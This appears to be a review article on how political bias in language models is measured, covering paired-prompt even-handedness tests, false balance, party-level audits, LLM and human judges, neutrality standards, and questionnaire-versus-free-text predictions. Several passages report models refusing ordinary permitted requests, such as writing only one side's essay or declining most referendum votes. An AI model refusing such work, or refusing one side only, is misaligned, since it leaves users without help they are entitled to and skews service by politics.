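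Harris and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 82.0% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts, and training on deliberately slanted texts lowered the score to 49.8%. Another version, trained on the same texts with labels describing each text's political slant, scored 64.8% when asked for unbiased answers, recovering about half of the loss. The original model was the most even-handed but refused 8.7% of requests, compared with 0.5% for the version trained with labels, a difference that the even-handedness scores don't show. The result is provisional because Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and a closely related Claude model wrote the training texts, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style.

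### Even-handedness with and without a lean

A model can pick the same side whenever it is forced to choose and still help both sides equally well, just as a barrister who votes Labour can represent a Conservative client as well as a Labour one. For example, a model might always pick "support" when a questionnaire asks about the Affordable Care Act, yet write equally good essays for and against the law.

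Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 come close to this description. Both leaned left on all of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, yet Claude treated 94% of Anthropic's prompt pairs equally and GPT-5 treated 89% equally. Anyone who predicted from the questionnaires that these models would refuse or sabotage conservative requests would usually have been wrong.

Consistency training provides more direct evidence that a model can become much more even-handed with only a modest change in its political lean. Phan and colleagues had their model choose between US policy proposals before and after training. Its preferences moved somewhat towards the centre but stayed in the same general range, while its sentiment consistency almost tripled.

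A model can also score near zero on the PCT and still treat paired prompts unequally. It might give left-wing answers to half of the test's statements and right-wing answers to the other half, but when asked for both essays on the Affordable Care Act, write the one in favour and refuse to write the one against. The refusal would not affect its score because the PCT contains no writing requests.

Chalkidis's immigration results for GPT 5.4 mini show a similar gap in free text. Users who wanted an argument for less immigration got a weaker one, which a test limited to requests for balanced texts would not have shown.

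An even-handedness score is therefore a better guide than a forced-choice test score for someone who wants help making a case. It is less useful to someone who asks for an essay about the Affordable Care Act without naming a side, because a model could argue both sides equally well on request and still praise the law whenever the user doesn't specify one. Detecting that bias requires neutral prompts like those in *IssueBench*.

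### When the two sides don't have equal evidence

Equal treatment is harder to justify when the facts support one side more than the other. Anthropic's judge checks for similarly strong evidence in both answers. A model asked to argue that human activity causes climate change, and then that it doesn't, could meet that standard only by leaving out good evidence on one side or exaggerating poor evidence on the other. Either would make the two positions look equally well supported when they aren't, which is called false balance.

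The problem is smaller for many political disputes. People can agree that the Affordable Care Act reduced the number of uninsured Americans and still disagree about its cost, its effect on premiums or whether the government should require people to buy insurance. A model can write a strong essay against the law without false claims, so it should leave out the old rumour that the law created "death panels" to decide who gets treatment.

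Equal help is a sensible standard for persuasive essays, because the user knows they will be one-sided. It is less suitable when a user asks what research supports a claim, because that user wants to know how good the evidence is. If there are 50 sound studies on one side and two weak ones on the other, equally impressive answers would mislead the user. Anthropic's test includes both kinds of request and weights every pair equally, so a truthful model could lose points on the second kind.

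Anthropic's guidelines for Claude call for factual accuracy on every topic, the best case for "most viewpoints" rather than all of them, and several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These limits are reasonable, but someone has to decide which viewpoints qualify, and an even-handedness score doesn't show whether they decided well. The paired-prompt test also doesn't measure accuracy, so two equally detailed essays could pass even if both contained invented statistics.

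Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to be truthful also moved it to the left, and conclude that developers need to correct for political bias afterwards. But if some of that movement came from more accurate answers, correcting it would make the model less truthful. They also accept that the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily the consensus position. Their method is better suited to judging tone and emphasis, such as whether the model adds a moral warning to only one of two similar essays, than to deciding what the model should say about facts.

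The risk of false balance is a good reason to choose the pairs carefully and check accuracy separately. Paired prompts are still useful, because most of the differences they are meant to detect, such as a refusal or a lecture for one side only, have little to do with which side the evidence supports.

### More than two parties

All of these evaluations focus on American politics and on a single answer to a single prompt. OpenAI says that early results from other regions show the same main kinds of bias, but its detailed results cover only US English. A single answer can miss behaviour that appears later in a conversation, such as Grok 3's increasing tendency to take sides in Timoneda's conversations about abortion. Because the requests state a side, the pairs don't show how a model answers the same question from different people. Testing that requires audits that vary the user's identity.

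Paired prompts also become impractical in countries with many parties. Seven parties can form 21 pairs, and many of those parties don't fall neatly on opposite sides. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) instead scored models separately on each party and compared the results. It covered seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash.

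The model had to explain a party's position on a policy statement from the Wahl-O-Mat or the StemWijzer. It received a short passage of evidence, based on the party's own explanation, and could answer freely. Three smaller models from other companies then answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it contained invented claims, criticism of the party's position, softer language than the party's or more certainty than the evidence justified.

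When the evidence was clear, the models treated the German parties fairly equally, with scores from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the researchers removed the evidence, made it vague or added a contradictory passage. Averaged across conditions, the gap between the best- and worst-treated party was 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. These figures aren't comparable with American results, because the gap between the extremes of seven or eight parties will usually be larger than the gap between two, even if all the differences are random.

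The largest gap appeared when there was no evidence. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway, and most of these answers were correct (93% for Claude and 79% for Qwen). Qwen did this especially often for Die Linke, a left-wing German party, which scored 28 points below the other parties. Peters and colleagues suggest that Qwen had stronger expectations about what Die Linke stands for, so the gap may have nothing to do with Qwen's politics. Users would still get less reliable information about that party, and a left–right score would not show this.

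The models also softened political language, much more for some parties than for others. The far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke were among the most affected, and the centre-left SPD was among the least, so this doesn't look like a simple preference for the left or the right. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 softened the language less, and the reduction was largest for the AfD. The evidence was the same in both versions, so the model was reacting partly to the party's name.

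This finding needs some caution because the three judges agreed less about softening than about other kinds of partiality, and no human raters checked their judgments. Rewriting the parties' explanations to produce the passages had also made the language more intense, so some of the softening may have brought it back towards the original. In the Dutch data, removing the names did not have the same effect.

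## Who decides whether an answer is slanted

Political orientation tests assign points to each answer option in advance, so nobody has to judge the answers. Open-ended answers have no preset points, so someone has to decide how far each one favours one side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a typical case. When researchers asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition because executions leave no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

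### Four ways to score a text

An agreement classifier only labels whether a text supports or opposes a statement, such as "the US should abolish the death penalty". The researchers make the political judgment beforehand, when they decide that support is the left-wing answer. This works well for texts with a clear position, but an answer that concedes a lot to the other side gets the same label as one that ridicules it.

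An LLM judge rates the whole text on a scale from left to right. It can take into account tone and omissions, such as the failure to mention victims' families, but researchers who use it assume that it places the centre correctly.

Another option is to compare the text with the language of politicians. Rozado did this in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. From the Congressional record he drew up two lists of 1,000 two-word terms, one for each party, that its members use disproportionately often. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a related measure for speeches: how likely a listener who knows nothing about the speaker is to infer the right party from a short passage. For a single term, the listener's confidence that the speaker is a Democrat would be

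$$P(\text{Democrat} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{r_D}{r_D + r_R}$$

where $r_D$ and $r_R$ are the rates at which Democrats and Republicans use it. If Democrats use a term three times as often, hearing it once makes the listener 75% sure. Nobody has to give an opinion about slant, but the method assumes that a text which sounds like a party also favours it. An essay that quotes a Democratic slogan in order to attack it would sound Democratic.

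Finally, researchers can ask ordinary readers, on the assumption that slant is whatever readers perceive as slant.

### What 10,007 Americans perceived

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose questions the Washington Post later borrowed, used readers' ratings on a large scale. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each. Each model's answer to each question received an average of at least 250 judgments. Respondents compared answers without knowing which model had written them, so their opinions of Elon Musk or OpenAI couldn't directly affect the result.

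According to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgments for each model. If a left slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a right slant as +1, a model with 45 judgments of "left", 40 of "none" and 15 of "right" scores −0.30. A model with 30 judgments of "left" and 70 of "none" would get the same score, so the average doesn't show how much respondents disagreed.

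For 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw a left slant in seven companies' models, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were indistinguishable from neutral.

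The researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025. This time Grok ranked furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model that respondents didn't rate as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. Grok's ranking is odd because it is usually the right-leaning exception. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's June 2026 test, so either xAI had changed it or the Post's reporter applied a different standard from the survey's respondents.

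Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents, especially Republicans, then perceived less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Some also changed in substance, such as a Google model's answer that gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. A slant rating can't show how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from the cautious vocabulary.

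Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that echoes their political views. That may be right, but liking an answer may also make someone less inclined to call it slanted.

### Is perceived slant bias?

Readers may mistake unwelcome facts for slant. *EVINCE* (2024) cites an example from a 2016 study of news coverage by Budak and colleagues, in which Republicans often saw reports of Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw them as neutral. If slant is measured by readers' ratings, a developer could improve a model's score by training it to leave out true statements that one party dislikes.

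Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe this explains their results. Their questions mostly concern trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and members of both parties saw a slant on many topics. The Democrats' ratings are the better argument, since a Democrat has no obvious reason to resent a case for abolishing the death penalty. But a Democrat can call an answer left-leaning without calling it unfair, because they may recognise the argument as typical of the left and also think it is correct.

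Some evidence suggests that readers don't separate fairness from agreement very well. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues. Some responses argued for one side only, and others gave each side a paragraph. On average, participants' fairness ratings for responses that argued only for their own side differed by at most 2% from their ratings for balanced ones. Their ratings of approval, bias and fairness also correlated strongly, so asking about bias instead of approval made little difference.

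This supports the objection, but even if readers favour texts they agree with, researchers can still learn something by comparing the ratings from each political side, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. Hall also accepts that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions. His example is Gemini's refusal in February 2024 to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had a worse effect on society.

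### How well language models judge political text

Surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, so most researchers use LLM judges and check a sample by hand. The judge's labels match the human ones well when it only has to identify a position. Elbouanani and colleagues hand-labelled 100 replies according to whether they supported a proposition, and the automatic labels reached an F1 score of 0.91 against theirs. The position is usually clear from the text, which might recommend either abolishing or keeping the death penalty, for example.

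A judge who labels a text liberal, neutral or conservative also has to decide how one-sided a neutral text may be, and people draw this line in different places. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), people who sorted political documents into left, centre and right agreed with each other only 64% of the time. The best of five models agreed with them almost as often, 62.7% of the time, but that still leaves disagreement on more than a third of the labels. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) reports a κ of around 0.5 between models and people who had to pick the neutral article out of three.

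κ also tends to be low when most texts are neutral. Suppose two judges each call 80% of answers neutral, 10% liberal and 10% conservative. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%, of the answers. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. With only two labels, each used half of the time, the same 80% would give a κ of 0.60. The κ of 0.38 in the log replay may therefore owe something to the large number of neutral answers.

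Some studies find much closer agreement between raters. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, GPT-4o rated news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). It agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other (weighted κ of 0.87 and 0.88). However, weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, and American television news includes openly partisan programmes that are easy to place. Chatbot answers are more often close to the middle, where a small difference of opinion changes the label.

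Agreement among LLM judges can also be misleading. Chalkidis found that models agreed with each other more than people did about which side a prompt took (κ of 0.86 against 0.76). Developers train models on overlapping texts and tune them in similar ways, so the models may place the political centre in the same spot. If that spot is further left than where readers place it, all the judges will rate a mildly left-leaning answer as neutral, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

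Labelling errors can also exaggerate a left slant. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared models' labels for 9,830 news articles with those of experts at AllSides, an organisation that rates the political leaning of news. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.55. An article's tone towards partisan subjects, such as Donald Trump or the Democratic Party, affected the models' labels two to three times as much as the experts'. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its F1 score to 0.72 and brought the effect of tone closer to the experts' level. Without such training, a model used as a judge may correctly identify the direction of a slant on partisan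 topics but exaggerate its size.

Party names can also influence a judge. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that models use these names as a shortcut when they label a text, much as human coders do. Removing the names before scoring is an easy precaution.

Few of these checks use human raters chosen to represent both parties. Fu and colleagues used three volunteers from their own laboratory, whose average ratings correlated at 0.63 with those of the LLM judges. The judges' scores therefore accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the human ratings, though the researchers had deliberately taken the sample from the condition in which the judges agreed least. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall included both parties in their survey and found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased.

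Hall uses this finding to argue against companies grading their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust such grades even if they are accurate. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies. Using a judge from another company answers only part of his criticism if both companies' models lean the same way. Such a judge may still be enough for ranking models, since Phan and colleagues found that LLM judges put models in the same order even though they differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias.

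### One answer and four neutral points

Even a perfect judge would need to know what to compare an answer with. Suppose a city wants to limit annual rent rises, and a user asks a chatbot what the limit should be. The chatbot recommends 6%. The left-wing party proposes 2% and the right-wing party 10%. The median voter, who has half of the electorate on either side, wants 4%. Most housing economists advise against any limit.

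| Standard | Neutral point | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | 6% | Neutral |
| Median voter | 4% | Slanted to the right |
| Expert consensus | No limit | Slanted to the left |
| Equal treatment | None | Depends on the chatbot's other answers |

The midpoint is easy to calculate, but a party can move it by making a more extreme proposal. The median voter is harder to manipulate but differs between countries and can be wrong about facts. Economists may know what a rent limit does to the supply of housing, but their expertise can't settle how to weigh a tenant's security against a landlord's income.

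If the standard is equal treatment, the recommendation by itself is neither neutral nor slanted. Phan and colleagues, who use this standard, argue that a strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias, since a person who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. To judge the chatbot, we would have to check whether it argues as well for a landlord as for a tenant, or cites economists as readily when their advice suits the left as when it suits the right.

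The standards also give different results in real data. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter was at about 0.30, so a model at 0.40 would be left of the midpoint between strong partisans but right of the median voter. The researchers conclude that political neutrality, and therefore "bias", isn't well defined, so they measure ideology instead.

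Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They recommend approximating neutrality, for example by refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling an answer as biased. Each approach has drawbacks. A refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and presenting all reasonable viewpoints requires someone to decide which ones are reasonable.

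Deciding whether an answer is slanted is difficult partly because neutrality can refer to procedures, aims or effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that an institution can't be neutral in its effects. A chatbot could apply the same rules to both sides of the rent debate, without intending to help either, and still persuade more readers to oppose a limit than to support one.

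Stray and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require a midpoint. They first discard every response that another one beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one side without getting less from its opponents. From the remaining set $\mathcal{P}$, they choose the response with the smallest gap in approval:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left|s_1(y) - s_2(y)\right|$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average approval scores from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows averages across all 20 issues for some of the responses tested.

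| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative arguments only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal arguments only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers divided the two sides no more than the balanced answers did, but both sides liked them less. Measuring only the gap in approval between the sides would have made both kinds of answer look equally neutral. The default answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama, like those of GPT-5.4, got more approval from liberals, which fits the left slant in the earlier survey.

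The balanced response met the standard best on 60% of the issues. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval of it was 26% lower than for a response that took their side, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

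Stray and colleagues limit their definition to questions about values. They expect it to encourage accuracy too, presumably because each side would object to false claims that help its opponents. Those objections wouldn't catch errors that both sides like. If voters of both parties liked a 4% limit on rent rises, an answer recommending it could score very well even if economists were right that it would worsen the housing shortage.

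## How well test scores predict other behaviour

Once researchers have chosen a standard for slant, they can check whether a questionnaire predicts it in open-ended use. This requires testing the same models with both the questionnaire and open-ended prompts, which few studies have done. The results are easy to misread because a score may correctly predict the direction of slant but not its size, its pattern across issues or the ranking of models. In this invented example, slant is the percentage of left-leaning answers minus the percentage of right-leaning ones.

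| | Test score | Slant, all answers | Slant on taxes | Slant on policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Model B | −4 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Model C | −2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The test correctly predicts that all three models slant left, but not how strongly. It ranks them in reverse order, giving the most extreme score to the model that slants least. The total scores also don't show that Model A is balanced on policing but not on taxes.

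The correlation between test scores and slant in free text depends only on how the models compare with each other. If all three models' free-text answers moved 50 points to the right, the test would be wrong about the direction every time, but the correlation would stay the same. Two studies can therefore both be right when one finds that tests and free text agree on direction and the other finds no correlation between them.

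### The same models on a questionnaire and in 48 referenda

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, by Joel Barmettler, compares models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real proposals. Barmettler gave 72 models Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice questionnaire, and analysed 66, excluding mainly those that refused too often. He then asked nine leading models to vote in 48 Swiss referenda. The comparison covers eight of them, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version.

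| | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75 policy questions | 48 national votes, March 2021 to March 2026 |
| Answer options | Yes, rather yes, rather no, no | Yes or no |
| Information in the main version | Explanation and arguments for and against | Official summary paragraph |
| Comparison | Answers of 184 members of parliament | Parties' official voting recommendations |
| Parties the models mostly agreed with | Social Democrats and Greens (left) | Die Mitte (centre) and FDP (centre-right) |

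For the referenda, agreement is simply the share of votes on which the model followed a party's recommendation. For Smartvote, Barmettler coded the four answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0 and calculated

$$\text{Agreement} = 100\left(1-\frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where the bar stands for an average over questions and party members. If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician "yes", their agreement on that question is about 94. If the politician answers "no", it is about 44.

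Barmettler then ordered six parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation (ρ) between each party's place in this order and each model's agreement with that party. A value of −1 would mean that a model's agreement falls with every step to the right. The eight models averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 in the referenda. All eight shifted in the same direction, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to shift either way (p = 0.008).

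This is good evidence that the models' average position depends on the test. Even within Smartvote, the closest party depends on how closeness is calculated, since the central position reported earlier comes from plotting the same answers on a two-dimensional map.

Barmettler also tested whether the models further left on Smartvote voted further left in the referenda. He found no detectable link (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55) and describes the two positions as decoupled, but eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.55, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, moderately positive or zero.

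The referendum votes were also forced choices, because the prompt required models to answer yes or no without elaboration. The experiment therefore compares one forced-choice format with another, and it can't show what these models would write if a Swiss user asked them to explain a proposal.

### Why the referendum results moved to the centre

Barmettler favours the explanation that models support progressive principles in the abstract but answer cautiously when asked about a specific bill. The materials only partly fit this, because many Smartvote questions are already specific, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questions also came with arguments for and against, which the main version of the referendum prompt left out.

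Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large showed a simpler kind of caution, voting no on 45 and 40 of the 48 proposals respectively and rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Voting no this often can look like centrism. If a left-wing party recommends a yes on 30 of the proposals and a centrist party on 22, a model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party 38% of the time and with the centrist party 54% of the time, even if it has no view on the proposals. But the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals, so this habit explains little about their results.

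Some models may have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referenda. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain the shift between parties, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a vote will match. But a centrist party is likely to be on the winning side more often than a party at the edge, so a model that repeated the results would probably look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referenda held after a model's release, though he had few such referenda.

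In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, models voted for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, and agreed more with left-wing and centrist parties than with conservative ones. The models were older and mostly small, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and were given only the part of each motion that proposed an action. The models, the countries or the kind of proposal could explain why this result differs from the centrist Swiss one. The result is evidence against Barmettler's prediction that concrete trade-offs will move models to the right in any country, although short motions may not make the trade-offs very clear.

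### Predicting errors about biased news

Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict how models label the news. Their 26 models rated 1,063 articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with those on Ground News, a site that combines assessments from three media-monitoring organisations. They then tried to predict three kinds of error:

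| Error | Questionnaire score used as predictor | p |
|---|---|---|
| Larger errors on far-right than on far-left articles | SapplyValues, cultural progressivism | 0.066 |
| Placing centrist articles too far left or right | 8Values, economic equality | 0.244 |
| | 8Values, societal progress | 0.790 |
| Size of errors on all right-leaning articles | PCT, economic axis | 0.855 |

None of the scores was a statistically significant predictor. Cultural progressivism came close, and its result corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37: more progressive models tended to have less extra trouble with far-right articles. But the 26 models made only 78 ratings of far-left articles between them, which works out at three articles, so one unusual headline could have changed this result considerably.

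The PCT result is closer to zero, with an implied correlation of about 0.04. A simpler check, using the published averages for the 26 models, gives a correlation of only about 0.02 between the PCT's economic score and the tendency to place articles further left than Ground News did. However, a study of 26 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.5 or higher, so the data rule out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

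The ratings used for comparison are also noisy, because Ground News rates outlets and every article gets its outlet's rating. If a far-right site publishes an ordinary report about a flood, a model that calls the report neutral is counted as wrong by three points.

It is also unclear which labelling errors a left-leaning model would make. It might recognise far-right articles more easily because they differ so much from its own answers, or it might rate moderate conservative articles as more extreme than they are. Finding no link between test scores and labelling errors is therefore weak evidence about whether the scores predict slant in a model's own writing.

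Debevc and colleagues changed the politics of individual models instead of comparing different models. Telling models to adopt political roles could change how well they performed sensitive classification tasks and how readily they applied a label, so political instructions can influence behaviour outside a questionnaire. But a role might influence both the test answers and the classifications even if the model's default score predicts nothing. The researchers also say that their results don't prove a simple mapping from PCT coordinates to harm.

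### Four methods applied to the same chatbots

The evidence for the direction of slant is much better. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied four methods to 20 chatbots, three of which used free text:

| Method | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Policy recommendations and comments on public figures | All closer to Democrats in Congress than to Republicans |
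| Policy positions | 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics | All mostly left-leaning |
| Attitude to public figures | 15 texts on each of 290 people | Generally more positive about left-of-centre figures |
| Questionnaires | The PCT and two other tests, ten times each | Left of centre on average on both axes |

Rozado also checked the vocabulary method on a million news articles from 48 outlets. Its results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets, so it can detect differences between openly partisan sources.

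The chatbots leaned in the same direction under all four methods and in the replay of real users' questions. Six base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly to the left under the other methods. Rozado suggests that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which could hide a slant that appears when the same model continues a text.

The methods are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. The vocabulary method used the same texts as the other two free-text methods, and GPT-4o mini labelled both the policy positions and the attitudes. One of the prompts asked the chatbot to discuss how the United States "could refine its policies" on a topic, which may invite proposals for new government programmes that a judge will often call left-leaning. But this wording can't explain why the chatbots were also more positive about left-of-centre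 politicians.

Rozado then combined the results into a ranking by standardising each measure and averaging all four:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a model's result on one measure, $\mu$ is the average across models and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Standardising puts vocabulary and questionnaire scores on a common scale, but a $z$ of 0 means average for the group, which can still be well to the left. The combined score also hides disagreement between measures. A model one standard deviation left of average on the questionnaires and one right of average in its policy recommendations gets the same result from these two measures as a model that is average on both.

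Rozado's ranking places Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the most biased, ahead of GPT-4o. He cautions that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking. Because the ranking combines different methods, it can't show whether the questionnaires alone would have put the chatbots in the right order.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a different order from Rozado's ranking when four models wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets. Researchers compared the summaries with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. Most summaries were balanced, but Gemini tended to the right compared with the other models and GPT slightly to the left. Summarising a report leaves less room for a model's own proposals than writing a policy recommendation, and the model versions may differ. Still,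 someone who used Rozado's ranking to choose a model for summarising news could have avoided Gemini for leaning left, when its summaries tended to the right of the other models'.

Researchers sometimes treat agreement on the direction of a model's political lean as evidence about its broader behaviour. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the PCT by citing Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean the same way on many tests. The paper says this finding suggests that the PCT "reliably captures broader model behavior", although only in structured settings, and cautions against reading its results as evidence of unconstrained political reasoning. That caution is important because Rozado's 2024 study compared questionnaires only with other questionnaires. His 2025 study supports the claim better, but only for the direction of the lean.

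### Whether a measured lean changes users' opinions

Many people care about slant because it might influence users. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,523 Americans, whose design and main analyses they had registered in advance. Participants considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of six conditions:

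- a three-minute conversation with a conservative-leaning or a liberal-leaning model that behaved naturally (two conditions)
- the same conversation with a model that had hidden instructions to argue the conservative or the liberal side (two conditions)
- a conversation with a model that had instructions to present both sides
- no conversation.

Participants then supported or opposed the proposal. The set-up didn't have them tell the model their existing position, and they didn't know which model they were using or whether it had instructions to argue a side.

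The researchers chose the models separately for each topic, based on the models' answers to survey questions. For gun control, the conservative-leaning group included Phi 4 and Grok 4.3, and the liberal-leaning group included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment therefore tests both persuasion and whether a model's survey answers on an issue predict its behaviour on that issue.

The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on users' opinions. The odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), where 1 means no movement towards the model's measured position. Telling a model to argue a side increased its effect by 10.6 percentage points compared with natural conversation. The instructions a company or customer gives a model can therefore affect users' opinions far more than the lean measured by a questionnaire.

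Aldahoul and colleagues note that the interval excludes the smallest effect they had registered as meaningful, an odds ratio of about 1.56, but that threshold is high. The upper end of the interval is an effect of about 1.4 percentage points, judging by how the study's other odds ratios convert. The researchers cite an average effect of 0.8 points for an advertisement in the 2020 presidential race. The data don't rule out an effect of that size from natural conversations, and many more people use chatbots than took part in the experiment.

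The missing effect could mean that the models expressed their measured positions without convincing anyone, or that those positions hardly appeared in the conversations. A check on the conversations gives some support to the second explanation. Steered conversations ended on the intended side 60% of the time, but natural ones ended on the side predicted by the survey positions only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance if every conversation ended on one side or the other. Blind ratings of what the models wrote would help settle which explanation is right.

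The contrast between the models may also have been small. Even the most conservative model available on a topic can be fairly moderate, since only about 3% of the issue positions in the survey were to the right of the average strong Republican. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, so it didn't test the effects of using the same chatbot for years.

### Why weak correlations can mislead

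Test scores are a poor guide to how language models differ in other behaviour when most of the models score alike. Similarly, height helps in basketball but is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional team, because nearly everyone there is tall. On the PCT's economic axis, 18 of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested scored between −2.5 and −5. In *PoliticsBench*, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 to 100. On Smartvote, the 66 models differed less along the main left–right dimension than the members of most individual Swiss parties did.

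The effect of a narrow range is easy to calculate if the underlying relationship stays the same. Let $r$ be the correlation in a varied group of models and $u$ the spread of test scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the spread in the varied one. The correlation in the narrower group is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 in a varied group of models and a narrower group has half the spread, the correlation in the narrower group is 0.55. It is lower because the models in that group differ less from one another, even though the test is just as accurate for each model.

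Rozado's study included two models at the extremes, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which were further trained on politically slanted text. All four methods placed them on the expected sides, although the vocabulary method placed RightwingGPT only slightly to the right. Methods that disagree about the small political differences between commercial chatbots can therefore still agree about large ones.

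*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which evaluates language models as judges of other models' answers, found that when scores are close together, small changes produce large changes in rank. In those cases, a model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. The study wasn't about politics, but the same arithmetic applies to chatbots separated by half a point on the PCT.

Noise weakens correlations further. Suppose the underlying political disposition of a group of models correlates at 0.8 with the true average slant of their writing. The test has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the models, and the measure of slant has a reliability of 0.5. The expected correlation between the two measures is

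$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}}R_{\text{text}}} = 0.8\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

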